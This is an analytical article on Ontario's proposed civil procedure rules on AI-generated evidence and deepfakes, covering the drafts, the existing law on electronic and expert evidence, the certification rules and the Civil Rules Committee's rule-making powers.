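# Ontario's proposed civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence

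## What Ontario is proposing

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on evidence made with artificial intelligence (AI). The committee consists of judges, lawyers and ministry officials and makes the procedural rules for the province's civil courts. One part of the draft deals with evidence that a party openly offers as AI-generated. The other deals with AI material that a party presents as something else, including deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images, made or altered with AI, that show something that never happened.

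On 3 November 2026 the legal newspaper Law Times reported that amended rules had gone to Ontario's attorney general, Doug Downey, whose approval they need. The report, Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026), relies mainly on Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal for Ontario, who chairs both the Committee and the Artificial Intelligence Subcommittee that drafted the rules. The rules were reworked after the Subcommittee consulted the profession in 2025. Lauwers called the result a "seriously amended set of rules" and expected revised text in November.

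November has passed, and as of 6 December 2026 neither a revised draft nor a filed regulation on AI evidence had surfaced. A finished rule would be hard to miss, because amendments to the civil rules are regulations and are published when filed. The Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Civil Rules Committee* (2021), a web page that the court keeps up to date, explains that they appear on e-Laws, the province's online collection of legislation, and that a notice goes on its Regulatory Registry. The newest amendment found is the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), filed on 12 August. The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)* (2026) lists nine changes in it, mostly to appeal procedure and the certification of quotations, and none governs evidence made with AI.

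The Committee keeps its deliberations and materials confidential, so a revised draft could exist without anyone outside knowing. A delay of a few weeks is also weak evidence of trouble. Even the August regulation, which made mostly routine changes, took five weeks to get from the Committee to the attorney general's approval.

### The two parts

For now, the best guide to the current version is a written summary that Lauwers gave to Law Times in October 2026. Its first part covers acknowledged AI evidence, which is material that a party discloses as wholly or partly the product of an AI system. Disclosure alone would not make the material admissible. A court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts (the instructions or questions that a person gave the system). It could also require evidence that the system is valid and reliable, meaning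 that it measures what it is supposed to measure and does so consistently. The two kinds of bias that Lauwers prioritizes are sampling bias, which arises when the data do not represent the people or things under study, and discrimination prohibited by the Ontario Human Rights Code. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, the judge would decide case by case how to handle them.

The second part covers unacknowledged AI evidence. Wilbur (2026) describes how a party would challenge it in *E-discovery is changing what lawyers ask and when they ask it*, a column in the magazine Canadian Lawyer. The party who suspects a fake must show, on a balance of probabilities, that the evidence could reasonably have been AI-generated. The party offering it must then provide evidence that it is authentic. If the court finds that the item is undisclosed AI content, the item is presumed inadmissible,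 and the party offering it must overcome that presumption to have it admitted. Neither of Wilbur's articles explains what would be enough to do that.

The premise of the rules, Lauwers writes in the summary, is that "judicial control, rather than prohibition, is the practical response to AI". On this view, courts cannot stop AI from arriving, but they can require enough openness to test what it produces, while protecting privilege (the confidentiality of dealings between lawyer and client) and keeping fabrications from distorting the outcome. This seems right up to a point. Banning AI material from court would exclude tools with a respectable scientific record. It would also do little about deepfakes, since people who fake recordings do not disclose it and courts would still have to detect the fakes. But judicial control requires judges and litigants to do the testing themselves, one case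 at a time.

### The terms

The Subcommittee's proposals would amend the Rules of Civil Procedure, which apply in the Superior Court of Justice and the Court of Appeal. Civil proceedings are lawsuits in which one party seeks a remedy from another over matters such as contracts, injuries, property or employment. Small claims, family and criminal cases have their own rules.

That limits the proposal's reach, because AI-generated material is also a problem in family and small claims cases, which a change to the Rules of Civil Procedure would not directly affect. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* covered a webinar in June 2026 at which Justice Jill Presser of the Superior Court described fabricated evidence in family cases, such as AI-generated text chains full of threats, as a serious and growing problem. Kathryn Manning, a Toronto litigator who sits on the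 Subcommittee, told Wilbur that a small claims judge had reported AI-generated materials arriving more and more often.

Suppose a cyclist sues a driver in the Superior Court over a collision and offers a recording as evidence. The cyclist is the recording's proponent. The trier of fact, which is the judge or, in some trials, a jury, decides what happened, such as whether the driver ran a red light.

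The court first decides whether the recording is admissible, meaning whether it may be considered at all. The trier of fact then decides how much weight to give it. A genuine photograph taken from far away at dusk might be admissible but carry very little weight. The presumption in the second part of the proposal applies at the admissibility stage, and Lauwers gave a reason for acting this early at the June webinar. Citing academic research, he said that a deepfake continues to influence people even after they learn it is fake. If so, an instruction to give it little weight comes too late. He suggested that neither the trial judge nor the other fact finders should decide whether an item is a deepfake.

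The burden of proof, or onus, determines which party loses on a point if the proof falls short. The usual civil standard is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Under the October 2026 summary, the burden starts with the challenger, here the driver, and some burden then shifts to the cyclist. Lauwers called a similar mechanism "a bit of a flip on onus" in June. It is unclear whether the cyclist would have to prove authenticity or only bring some evidence of it, which is a lighter duty. Wilbur's description in Canadian Lawyer fits either reading.

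The collision can also illustrate each kind of AI evidence. If the cyclist's expert uses an AI program to estimate the car's speed from measurements of the scene, and names the program in the report, the estimate is acknowledged AI evidence. Law Times credits the term to Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo. Its examples are accident reconstruction and probabilistic genotyping, in which software calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. Law Times uses the term for AI systems that have good science behind them and are open to scrutiny. In the October 2026 summary, evidence is acknowledged if the use of AI is disclosed, and the court then examines the science. This broader usage is safer because the judge is supposed to examine whether the science is good, so the definition shouldn't presuppose it.

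Now suppose the cyclist offers a voice message in which the driver admits to texting at the wheel, but someone faked it with a cloning program and samples of the driver's voice. This is unacknowledged AI evidence, even if the cyclist received the message from a third person and honestly believed it, because the category depends on how a party presents the item to the court.

Finally, a passing car's dashcam did record the collision, but the picture is blurred, so someone uses AI software to sharpen it until the colour of the traffic light is visible. This is AI-enhanced evidence. Nobody disputes the collision, but the red light in the sharpened video may have come from the software rather than the original footage.

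The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, distinguishes between generated and enhanced evidence in its submission to the Subcommittee, *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025). The Commission took the distinction from the legal scholar Mary D. Fan, who considers enhanced evidence much more common and warns that the line between the two is not clear-cut. Generated evidence need not be deceptive. One of Fan's examples is a video in which a dead man appears to speak at his killer's sentencing. The Commission wanted the rules to cover both kinds expressly.

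It is uncertain whether they now do. If the cyclist tells the court about the sharpening, the dashcam video probably belongs under the first part, as something that AI produced "in part". If the cyclist says nothing, the result depends on whether "AI-generated" in the text of the rule includes a genuine recording that software has altered. If it does, a real video could be presumptively excluded because a party didn't mention a routine clean-up, but if it doesn't, the second part could fail to cover a misleading enhancement.

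None of these examples involves an invented case citation. Lauwers told Wilbur that the most common AI issues at the appellate level are hallucinated citations, which refer to cases that an AI system made up, and quotations that AI has altered. Those are faults in legal argument, which concerns what the law is and how it applies, while evidence concerns what happened. A judge who doubts a citation can look up the case, but can't look up whether a driver left a voice message. Wilbur's report in Law Times conflates the two problems by presenting the evidence rules as a response to hallucinated citations. Ontario deals with citations separately, by requiring whoever signs a written argument to certify the authorities in it.

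### Three versions

The proposal has changed a good deal since 2025, so a statement about "the rule" can be true of only some versions.

In mid-July 2025, the Subcommittee sent out the first version for comment. It had four provisions: a definition of AI, a disclosure requirement, a test for fabricated evidence, and criteria for expert evidence (opinion on technical matters that a court would ordinarily hear from a qualified person). The Law Commission of Ontario reprinted all four in full in its submission of 15 September 2025. Two other accounts from that autumn are consistent with that text: the Ontario Bar Association's *Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*. The bar association thought the scope of the disclosure provision was unclear, and asked the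 Subcommittee to specify that it applied to factual evidence and left expert evidence to the fourth provision.

The contents of the December 2025 version are much harder to establish, because the main source quotes only the passages that the Law Commission wanted to amend. That source is *AI and Bias* (Lindsay, 2025), a further submission from the Commission. Lindsay wrote it on 1 December 2025, the day the Subcommittee circulated new documents and the day before a consultation session on bias. The quoted passages show that Rule 1 now dealt with disclosure, Rule 2 with deepfakes and Rule 3 with expert evidence, and that parts of Rules 1 and 3 kept the July wording. Rule 2 now referred to bias, which Lindsay found odd because the other two rules did not.

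The only source for the third version is the October 2026 summary, as Wilbur quotes and paraphrases it in the two articles of 3 November. The judge who led the drafting wrote the summary, so it is good evidence of what the rules are meant to do, but it is weaker evidence of their wording, which lawyers will argue over. There may also have been drafts in between, since Lauwers said in June 2026 that a new consultation package would soon go out to the profession.

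| | July 2025 proposals | December 2025 version | October 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is available | Full text of four provisions | Fragments of Rules 1 to 3 | A description, without rule text |
| Disclosure | The proponent must identify the program and the categories of training data, and support the output as valid and reliable | Rule 1 keeps the requirement of validity and reliability | The court may require the system, training data, inputs, prompts, and support for validity and reliability |
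| Fabricated evidence | If the item is believable and could reasonably be fabricated, it stays out unless its probative value (how far it helps to prove a fact) exceeds its prejudicial effect (how far it may mislead) | Rule 2 covers deepfakes; most of its wording is not public | The challenger shows that the item could reasonably be AI-generated, and the proponent answers with evidence of authenticity; undisclosed AI content is presumptively inadmissible |
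| Expert evidence | Six requirements, plus the judge's discretion | Rule 3 keeps at least part of the July list | Not one of the two parts |
| Bias | No mention | In Rule 2 only | Sampling bias and discriminatory bias are priorities |

Another body, the Civil Rules Review Working Group, has been working on an overhaul of Ontario's civil rules as a whole. Its final report of December 2025 is separate from this proposal, though the press often covers the two together.

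Most of the detailed public criticism addresses the 2025 drafts, and some of it may no longer apply, most clearly the criticism about bias. Lindsay paraphrased Lauwers as saying at an October 2025 town hall that bias was too complex to write into a rule until there was more research on how to measure it. A year later, Lauwers's own summary listed two kinds of bias among the first things a court should consider.

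## How Ontario courts test electronic and expert evidence now

Ontario has no rule of evidence written for AI. If the cyclist offered the faked voice message today, the judge would apply provisions on computer records in force since 2000 and appeal decisions that are mostly about text messages. For the expert's estimate of the car's speed, the judge would use the test from a 1994 Supreme Court of Canada case about psychiatric evidence. Since 2024, lawyers and experts have also had to certify that the sources they cite are real.

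### How an electronic item gets into evidence

Evidence must first be relevant, meaning it helps prove or disprove a fact that matters in the case. This requirement seldom excludes fakes, because people usually fabricate evidence to prove or disprove such a fact.

Ontario's *Evidence Act* (1990) governs proof in matters under provincial authority, and section 34.1 sets out how to authenticate any "electronic record". The term covers data "recorded or stored on any medium in or by a computer system", including printouts and displays. Under subsection (4), whoever offers a record must prove that it is authentic, which takes "evidence capable of supporting a finding" that the record "is what the person claims it to be".

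The second phrase means that the proponent has to prove their own claim about what the evidence is. If the cyclist claims that the file is a voice message from the driver, showing that it is an audio file isn't enough. The first phrase makes the proof fairly easy, because at this stage the judge decides only whether someone could reasonably find that the message is genuine, not whether it is. The cyclist's testimony that the message came from the driver's number, in what sounded like the driver's voice, would normally be enough.

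The proponent may then have to satisfy the best evidence rule, under which a party should prove what a document says by producing the original. Computer files have no original in the ordinary sense, so subsection (5) substitutes "proof of the integrity of the electronic record". A party can prove integrity by showing either that the system that recorded or stored the data was sound or that reliable encryption protected the record.

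Subsection (7) makes the first of these easier with a presumption. In the absence of evidence to the contrary, a party proves the system's integrity by establishing any one of these facts:

- The computer or similar device was working properly at the relevant times, or any malfunction left the record unaffected, and nothing else gives "reasonable grounds to doubt" that the system was sound.
- The opposing party recorded or stored the record.
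- An outsider to the lawsuit recorded or stored it in the ordinary course of business, and not under the control of the party now offering it.

The cyclist could use the first route by swearing that the phone worked normally. If a telephone company had kept the message on its servers, the third might also be available. For either route, it is enough to file an affidavit (a sworn written statement) made to the best of the person's "knowledge and belief". The driver can cross-examine whoever swore the affidavit, but needs the court's permission to cross-examine the outsider who stored the record.

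Evidence that passes these tests can still face other objections. Section 34.1 changes only the rules on authentication and best evidence, so the rule against hearsay (out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true) and the judge's power to exclude evidence whose prejudicial effect outweighs its probative value still apply. Some of those other rules make machine-made material easier to admit. Section 35 of the same Act admits records that a business makes in its ordinary course, at or near the time of the event, if the party offering them gives seven days' notice. The maker's lack of personal knowledge affects only the records' weight. An AI-written summary of a customer's telephone call could arguably be admitted this way, with no inquiry into how accurately the system summarizes calls.

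In the last step, the trier of fact decides how much weight to give an admitted item, and may give it none. Most of the scrutiny of a suspicious recording happens at this stage, when the trier of fact can compare it with everything else in the case.

The federal *Canada Evidence Act* (1985) applies instead in criminal prosecutions and in civil matters under Parliament's authority, such as bankruptcy. Its authentication test (section 31.1) and presumption (section 31.3) are nearly the same as Ontario's. The one difference in the best evidence provisions is that the federal Act requires proof of the system's integrity, while Ontario's requires proof of the record's. Ontario's wording is better suited to a dispute about a fake, but the advantage mostly disappears in practice because a party can prove the record's integrity by proving the system's.

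### How low the threshold is

The leading Ontario decision on authentication is R. v. C.B. (2019), a criminal appeal that the Canadian Technology Law Association summarizes in *Keep an Eye on those Texts & Photos* (2019). The defence relied on text messages between a complainant and one of the accused. The complainant accepted that the phone number was hers but denied writing some of the messages, and suggested that the accused had put a monitoring app on her phone. The trial judge gave the messages no value, partly because nobody had called forensic evidence about them.

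The Court of Appeal for Ontario held that this was a mistake. Justice David Watt wrote that a court should infer that a message came from the owner of the number unless evidence, rather than speculation, gives "an air of reality" to the claim that it did not. Even a realistic possibility of tampering would normally affect only the weight of the messages, not their admissibility. Watt added that the trier of fact can still decline to find an admitted item genuine.

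Appeal courts elsewhere in Canada agree. In *S.J. c. R.*, 2024 QCCA 253, the Quebec Court of Appeal described the threshold as low both at common law (law developed through judges' decisions) and under section 31.1. *Watt's Criminal Law and Evidence Newsletter* (Thomson Reuters, 2021) reports that Newfoundland and Labrador's Court of Appeal used the same standard in *R. v. Martin*, requiring "some evidence" that the document is what it purports to be.

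All of these are criminal cases under the federal Act, but there is little reason to expect courts to read Ontario's more strictly. Both statutes derive from a model law, the Uniform Electronic Evidence Act of 1998. *Smartphone Evidence R v Avanes et al* (2016), a case comment on the Canadian legal website Slaw by the chair of the model law's drafting group, reports a ruling that the federal Act's section 31.1 merely codified the common law. In Lenihan v. Shankar, a family case, Justice McGee reached the same conclusion about Ontario's section 34.1(4).

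Lenihan best shows what the present law can do because it was full of fakes. CAN-TECH Law's *How Deep is Your Fake?* (2021) describes the case, a custody dispute in which each parent accused the other of fabricating messages. The father offered five months of texts he had exported from his phone with an app. The mother called them fake, but she refused to produce her own copies and had earlier admitted to sending a number of them. The judge accepted the texts.

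The mother offered emails supposedly from the father, but they matched her writing style, included facts he did not know, and carried marks showing that they had been printed from her account. She had also created two accounts on a co-parenting app, one in his name, and written both sides of the conversation. McGee found the emails fake but admitted them as evidence of the mother's efforts to damage the father's reputation. A rule that excludes fakes needs to allow this use, because a fake can be valuable evidence against the person who made it.

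McGee did not find the outcome reassuring. She warned that an email that looks authentic on first reading may prove false only "when examined within the evidence as a whole", and that courts could not do this work alone.

The Court of Appeal gave a similar warning in R. v. Aslami (2021), which CAN-TECH Law also discusses. The court overturned convictions for firebombing a home because the trial judge had not dealt properly with doubts about who sent a series of incriminating messages. The defence argued that the accused's ex-wife and her new boyfriend were framing him. Some messages came from the app TextNow, and the prosecution had called no expert on how the app worked or whether a user could change the sender's name or the date. Justice Nordheimer wrote that trial judges "need to be rigorous in their evaluation of such evidence".

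A party doesn't need an expert to get a text message admitted, but may well need one to persuade a court to rely on it, especially where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. That distinction mainly explains why the trial judge in C.B. erred by expecting forensic evidence, while the prosecution in Aslami erred by not calling any. A civil plaintiff has a lighter burden of proof, so the driver in a collision case gets less protection from Aslami than an accused person did.

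### The test for expert evidence

Witnesses normally testify about what they saw or heard and leave the conclusions to the trier of fact, but experts may give opinions. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Mohan* (1994) set four requirements for those opinions: relevance, necessity in assisting the trier of fact, the absence of any other rule that excludes the evidence, and a properly qualified expert. Courts now treat these requirements as the first of two stages. At the second, the judge may still exclude the opinion if its potential risks outweigh its benefits, as the Court of Appeal for Ontario explained in *R. v. McManus*, 2017 ONCA 188.

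Necessity is a demanding requirement because an opinion must be more than helpful, which was the standard before Mohan, according to *The Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Canada*, a journal article on the case law. *Admissibility of Expert Opinion Evidence* (2017) collects later statements of the point, including Justice Binnie's that an expert should supply "special knowledge that the ordinary person would not know". The estimate of the car's speed probably qualifies, because few jurors can calculate a speed from skid marks and measurements. An AI system's rating of the driver's honesty from facial expressions would be much harder to justify as necessary, because judging witnesses is the trier of fact's job.

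The law on impartiality comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *WBLI c. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), which lawyers usually call White Burgess. Shareholders had sued their company's former auditors for negligence after a different accounting firm, Grant Thornton, found apparent problems in the auditors' work. The shareholders then retained a partner from another Grant Thornton office as their expert. The auditors objected that both she and her firm could be liable if the court rejected the firm's approach.

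The motions judge struck out her evidence, reasoning that an expert must both be and appear impartial. The Supreme Court disagreed. Experts have a duty to give the court fair, objective and non-partisan help, and a court should not hear one who is unable or unwilling to do so. Lesser concerns about independence belong in the overall weighing of the risks and benefits of admitting the evidence. *SCC Clarifies Test for Qualifying as an Expert Witness* (2015), by the law firm Hicks Morley, highlights what the Court called the "acid test": whether the expert would hold the same opinion no matter which side had hired them.

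Expert opinion based on new science must meet a further requirement, which is the closest existing law to the first part of Ontario's proposal. According to Criminal Notebook, an online guide to Canadian criminal law, if the science is novel or contested, or an established technique is used for a new purpose, the party offering the opinion must also show that the underlying science is reliable for that purpose. A program that performs well on highway collisions might therefore need separate evidence of its reliability before an expert could use it to analyze a bicycle accident at a city intersection.

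When an expert relies on AI, an Ontario judge can already require evidence that the program works, exclude an opinion that the expert cannot explain, and consider whether the expert's estimate is worth the cost of a dispute over the software. But the judge has no fixed list of things to ask about, such as the training data or the error rate. The July 2025 proposals would have supplied roughly such a list. Section 12 of Ontario's Evidence Act also constrains these disputes by limiting each side to three expert witnesses unless the judge allows more. A party who needs one expert on collisions and another on machine learning has used two of the three.

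All of this law also assumes that there is an expert, since a program cannot owe a duty to the court or be cross-examined. Suppose the cyclist files a printout of the program's result without an expert. If the cyclist claims only that the printout is what the program produced, section 34.1(4) is easy to satisfy, and the estimate may still be badly wrong. The driver would have a good objection that the printout is an opinion and needs an expert to support it, but the driver's lawyer has to notice the problem and raise it.

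### The certification rules

Ontario has already changed its civil rules three times to deal with unreliable sources, each time by requiring a signed statement in a factum (a party's written legal argument) or an expert's report. *O. Reg. 383/23* (2023) applied this requirement to factums on appeal. *O. Reg. 384/24* (2024) extended it to all factums and to expert reports, and *O. Reg. 275/26* added quotations.

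| Regulation | In force | Who signs | What they certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| O. Reg. 383/23 | 1 January 2024 | The person signing the certificate in an appeal factum | That they are satisfied every listed authority is authentic |
| O. Reg. 384/24 | 1 December 2024 | For any factum, the party's lawyer or someone the lawyer specifically authorizes; for a report, the expert | The same for every authority cited in the factum; for experts, also other documents and records in the report, with exceptions |
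| O. Reg. 275/26 | 1 September 2026 | The same people, and expressly a party without a lawyer | That quotations accurately reproduce the source |

"Authority" here means a legal source such as a decided case. The signer doesn't have to investigate each one, because the rules treat authorities as authentic, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if they come from government or court websites, commercial publishers of decisions, or CanLII (a free online database of Canadian law). For expert reports, the rules treat material from scholarly journals and commercial publishers of research on the subject similarly.

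None of the regulations includes a reason for the change, and each is hard to connect to a particular event, though the general background is clear. Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson (2026), in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, count nearly a thousand reported cases worldwide since 2023 in which lawyers or litigants submitted wrong or non-existent citations, and they cite Ontario's certificate as an example of how courts have responded. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, dates one of the first known Canadian examples to early 2024, when a British Columbia court flagged invented cases in a lawyer's argument. That case cannot have prompted O. Reg. 383/23, which the Committee made in November 2023. The 2026 change was most likely a response to the problem Lauwers described to Wilbur, of AI-altered quotations appearing in appeals.

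Some courts have gone further through practice directions and notices, which tell lawyers how to conduct cases before the court. Merminod and colleagues list the Federal Court and courts in Nova Scotia, Yukon and Manitoba as requiring lawyers to disclose whether and how they used AI. They cite Ontario for its certificates, not for such a duty. Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in their submissions would do little about fake evidence that a client or stranger had made before the lawyer saw it.

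The certificates have the same limitation. If the cyclist's lawyer quotes the faked voice message in a factum, the lawyer does not have to certify that it is authentic, because a voice message is not an authority. Experts must also certify the documents and records in their reports, but O. Reg. 384/24 exempts evidence that the expert analysed and that the party calling the expert supplied. An expert who studies the sharpened dashcam video for the cyclist therefore does not have to certify that the video is authentic.

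The exception is sensible because a collision engineer usually does not know where a client's video came from. As a useful safeguard, the expert must give details of any doubts about the authenticity of that evidence. An engineer who noticed impossible shadows in the video, for example, would have to report them. However, the expert has no duty to look for reasons to doubt the evidence.

Under the quotation rule, an expert who transcribes part of the voice message must now certify that the transcription is accurate. The expert could do so honestly even if the message were fake. The certificates also don't establish that a program's output is sound, since an expert can cite real articles, quote them correctly and still rely on a model that gives bad estimates.

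### Whether new rules are needed

The Toronto Lawyers' Association made the most direct challenge to the need for new rules in a letter to Lauwers on 11 September 2025, which Law Times reported. The association argued that judges can already interpret the civil rules, statutes and case law to cover AI-generated evidence. It pointed to the safeguards for electronic records in both Evidence Acts, and asked why the Subcommittee wanted a different test for content that might be fake. Its president, Anna Wong, noted that people were doctoring photographs and videos long before AI, and that the law already requires parties to show that such evidence is authentic. But Wong said the association was "not necessarily saying yes or no" and wanted to hear more of the Subcommittee's reasoning.

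Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specializes in electronic evidence, thinks the existing law is inadequate. She told Mach that the legislation presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if a properly working system stored it, and that many deepfakes can easily meet this standard. She said courts first ask, "is it technically a photograph?", and if it is, they admit it and consider its weight afterwards.

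The statutory text supports the association on two points. A deepfake is data stored on a computer, so it is an electronic record under section 34.1 regardless of how it was made, and the proponent already has the burden of authenticating it. The Subcommittee's reply that neither Evidence Act explicitly addresses these issues is true but not very strong, since courts have applied the Acts to text messages, which neither Act mentions.

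Friedman's description of the presumption is also broader than the text. The presumption in subsection (7) concerns the system and applies only "for the purposes of subsection (5)", the best evidence rule. The cyclist must still authenticate the voice message under subsection (4). Proving that a file is a photograph is not enough to authenticate it, because the proponent must show that it is what they claim it to be, and parties always claim something more specific. The federal Act also separates authentication from best evidence.

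These corrections do little to help the driver. The cyclist testifies to receiving the voice message and recognizing the voice, which is some evidence that it came from the driver, and the cyclist may sincerely believe it. The phone was working properly, so the presumption applies and the best evidence rule is no obstacle. The driver can try to rebut the presumption, but the phone stored exactly what it received. A test of storage can expose a recording that someone altered after it was saved on a reliable system, but it is of little use when the recording was false from the beginning. Friedman is therefore right about the result, but it comes from a low authentication threshold combined with a test of storage, not from a presumption that the message is genuine.

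Perhaps courts should make better use of the rules they have before adding new ones. A contributor to Slaw with long experience of electronic records systems argues that courts completely ignore the requirement to prove a system's integrity. That overstates the problem. Law Times' *Presumption of integrity created for electronic documents system* summarizes a drug case in which an appeal court did examine the point, and a majority found that data from a Samsung phone satisfied the federal presumption. But even if courts enforced the requirement conscientiously, it would not catch the voice message, for the reason just given.

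Judges could instead read "capable of supporting a finding" more strictly, now that convincing fakes are easy to make. Justice Brock Jones of the Ontario Court of Justice seemed to have something like this in mind in R. v. Medow (2025), when he warned, in a passage that Merminod and colleagues quote, that courts must not let the authentication hearing be "rendered meaningless". But trial judges have limited room to adopt a stricter reading, because in C.B. the province's highest court treated even a realistic claim of tampering as a matter of weight. This is a problem for the association's position, because trial judges are not free to adopt the interpretation of existing law that would do most against deepfakes.

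The association's best evidence is Lenihan, where Justice McGee exposed a series of fakes under the existing statute, without any special rule. The case should count for a lot, but the mother's fabrications were clumsy, and McGee was sitting without a jury and had a long history of genuine messages to compare them with. A court faced with a cloned voice in a collision case between strangers might have none of those advantages.

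No one knows how often parties try to use deepfake evidence in civil cases. Mach found no reported civil ruling in Canada on such an attempt. Emily Hazlett, a class action defence lawyer, told Mach that this should not provide "false comfort", because a successful deepfake is by definition undetected. She's right that the lack of rulings proves little, but it also can't show that courts are missing many fakes.

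The need for new rules is easier to dispute when a party discloses its use of AI, because judges can already insist on reliability when an expert relies on a novel program. A rule would mainly add consistency and some protection against AI output submitted without an expert. For undisclosed fakes, existing law has a gap at the admissibility stage, which matters most if Lauwers is right that a deepfake keeps influencing people who know it is fake. Closing that gap would mean requiring more of the proponent than section 34.1(4) now does, and it is unclear whether a rules committee can change a threshold set by statute.

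## How the rules are being made, and how far they can change the law of evidence

Until 1941, Ontario's judges wrote the civil rules alone. In a 1939 survey of the province's courts, Master F.H. Barlow proposed adding practising lawyers, because he thought a barrister often sees a matter from the litigant's standpoint more clearly than a judge does. The legislature agreed, and in 1984 it gave the Committee its present form, with more members and wider powers. Those powers determine whether the Committee can set a stricter test for admitting a suspicious recording than the Evidence Act does.

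### Who makes the rules

The Committee has 29 members, according to the list on the Court of Appeal for Ontario's website. Sixteen are judges: four from the Court of Appeal, eleven from the Superior Court and one from the Small Claims Court. Nine are lawyers from the private bar, including Kathryn Manning, whom the Law Society of Ontario appointed. The other four represent the attorney general or work for the ministry.

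The Committee has no seat reserved for a forensic examiner or a computer scientist. Technical knowledge has to reach it through consultation or through the Subcommittee, which can include outsiders. The chairs of the Committee and the Subcommittee jointly choose the Subcommittee's members, and Lauwers holds both positions. He has also given the only public account of the latest rules. This gives one person a lot of influence, although the full Committee still has to vote for the rules and the attorney general has to approve them.

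Anyone may propose a rule change by writing to the Committee's secretary. If the subject is complex, a subcommittee studies it and usually consults the profession. The Committee then debates the proposal in principle, often amends it, and votes. If the proposal passes, a legislative drafter turns it into a rule. The Committee debates the wording, sometimes changes it, and votes on the final text. The rule then goes to the attorney general, and once he approves it, the government files it as a regulation.

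The Committee's debates and papers are confidential, so outsiders can expect to see a draft only during consultation. Some drafts circulate more widely than others. Another subcommittee, which is studying when an appeal should suspend a court order, posted its consultation paper on the Committee's web page and invited comments until 27 June 2026. The same page, last modified in April 2026, gives only a one-sentence mandate for the Artificial Intelligence Subcommittee.

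### The proposal so far

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-July 2025 | The Subcommittee sends out four draft provisions for comment |
| 11 to 17 September 2025 | The Toronto Lawyers' Association, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Bar Association reply |
| 27 October 2025 | Town hall on the proposals |
| 1 December 2025 | The Subcommittee circulates new documents |
| 2 December 2025 | Consultation session on AI and bias |
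| 18 June 2026 | Lauwers tells a webinar that lawyers will soon receive a new consultation package |
| October 2026 | Lauwers gives Law Times a written summary of the amended rules |
| 3 November 2026 | Law Times reports that the rules have gone to the attorney general |

In the September replies, the Toronto Lawyers' Association questioned the need for the rules, while the Law Commission of Ontario wrote that it "fully supports" new rules dedicated to AI evidence.

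It is unclear whether the consultation announced in June 2026 happened. No copy of the consultation package, or of any reply to it, has surfaced, and Wilbur's November account goes straight from the 2025 consultation to the amended rules. Law Times reported that Lauwers told the webinar the package would include the quotation rule that is now in O. Reg. 275/26. But the government filed that regulation on 12 August, less than eight weeks after the webinar. That left very little time to send out a package, collect comments, vote and get the attorney general's approval, so the quotation rule probably went ahead separately.

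The Subcommittee may have sent the rest to a few organizations, or it may have dropped the idea. If it dropped the idea, the profession may never have had a general opportunity to comment on the rules as Lauwers now describes them. The power to ask for prompts, for example, was not in the July 2025 proposals.

It is also unclear what stage the rules have reached. Law Times reported that the amended rules had gone to Downey, but also that revised text was still expected. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the usual procedure, in which the Committee votes on a rule's final wording before the attorney general receives it. If the Committee followed that procedure, the text already existed in early November, "expected" referred to its publication, and only approval and filing remain. But the Committee may have approved the rules only in principle and sent them to Downey while a drafter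 was still working on the wording. In that case the Committee has to debate and vote on the text again, and it typically meets only four times a year.

The word "revised" slightly suggests that the drafting is unfinished, but it is Wilbur's paraphrase of Lauwers and so only weak evidence. If the text is finished, anyone who still wants to change the rules has only the attorney general to persuade, but if it has to go back to the Committee, the most important details could still change, such as how much the proponent of a suspected fake has to prove.

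### The power to change evidence law

Substantive law determines people's rights and obligations, while procedure determines how they enforce them in court. A rules committee mainly deals with procedure. Evidence law fits neither category neatly, because a rule about what a judge may consider can decide who wins.

In *Circosta v. Lilly* (1967), the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that a rule about evidence was beyond the power of the rules committee of the day. Justice Kelly accepted that the rule was procedural in a broad sense, but found that it "clearly purports to effect an alteration of the substantive law". He thought it was very similar to a rule that would let parties prove certain facts by hearsay. He held that only the legislature could take away a substantive right in this way. English law was similar at the time. Lord Denning said in *In re Grosvenor Hotel, London (No 2)* (1964)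 that the English rules committee could regulate procedure but "cannot alter the rules of evidence".

Under Circosta, Ontario's proposed rule on deepfakes would probably have failed, because a presumption of inadmissibility does much more than organize a hearing. The legislature has since allowed the Committee, through section 66(2) of the Courts of Justice Act, to make rules on a list of subjects "even though they alter or conform to the substantive law". In an essay on the Court of Appeal for Ontario's website, Lauwers, the judge leading the work on the AI rules, writes that the subsection was "plainly intended to overrule" Circosta. He reads it fairly modestly, as authorizing "supplementation or interstitial change" within the listed areas, which means the Committee may add to the law or fill gaps in it. That does not obviously cover replacing one test of authenticity with a stricter one.

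The list itself is also less helpful to the Committee than one might expect. Ontario's *Courts of Justice Act* (1990), as it stood in 2006, listed 25 subjects, and neither evidence nor proof was among them. The legislature has amended section 66 since then, for example by moving the approval of rules from the provincial cabinet to the attorney general, so a lawyer challenging the rules would need to start from the current list. In the 2006 list, two items mention admissibility:

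- Discovery (the exchange of documents and questioning of parties before trial) and other disclosure before a hearing, including "the admissibility and use of that discovery and disclosure".
- Independent experts whom the court appoints, including the admissibility and use of their reports.

Several other items are broad enough to matter, including the conduct of proceedings, the examination of witnesses, preparation for trial, and "the mode and conduct of trials".

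The rules on acknowledged AI evidence fit this list reasonably well. If the cyclist's expert uses a program to estimate the car's speed, a duty to identify the program and its training data before trial is a form of disclosure, so the Committee can probably also make a rule excluding the estimate if the cyclist refuses. A separate requirement to prove that the program is valid and reliable is harder to fit within the list. The item on experts doesn't help, because it covers experts appointed by the court, and the cyclist hired this one. The Committee would have to rely on the broader items, or argue that an expert's report is part of the disclosure before trial.

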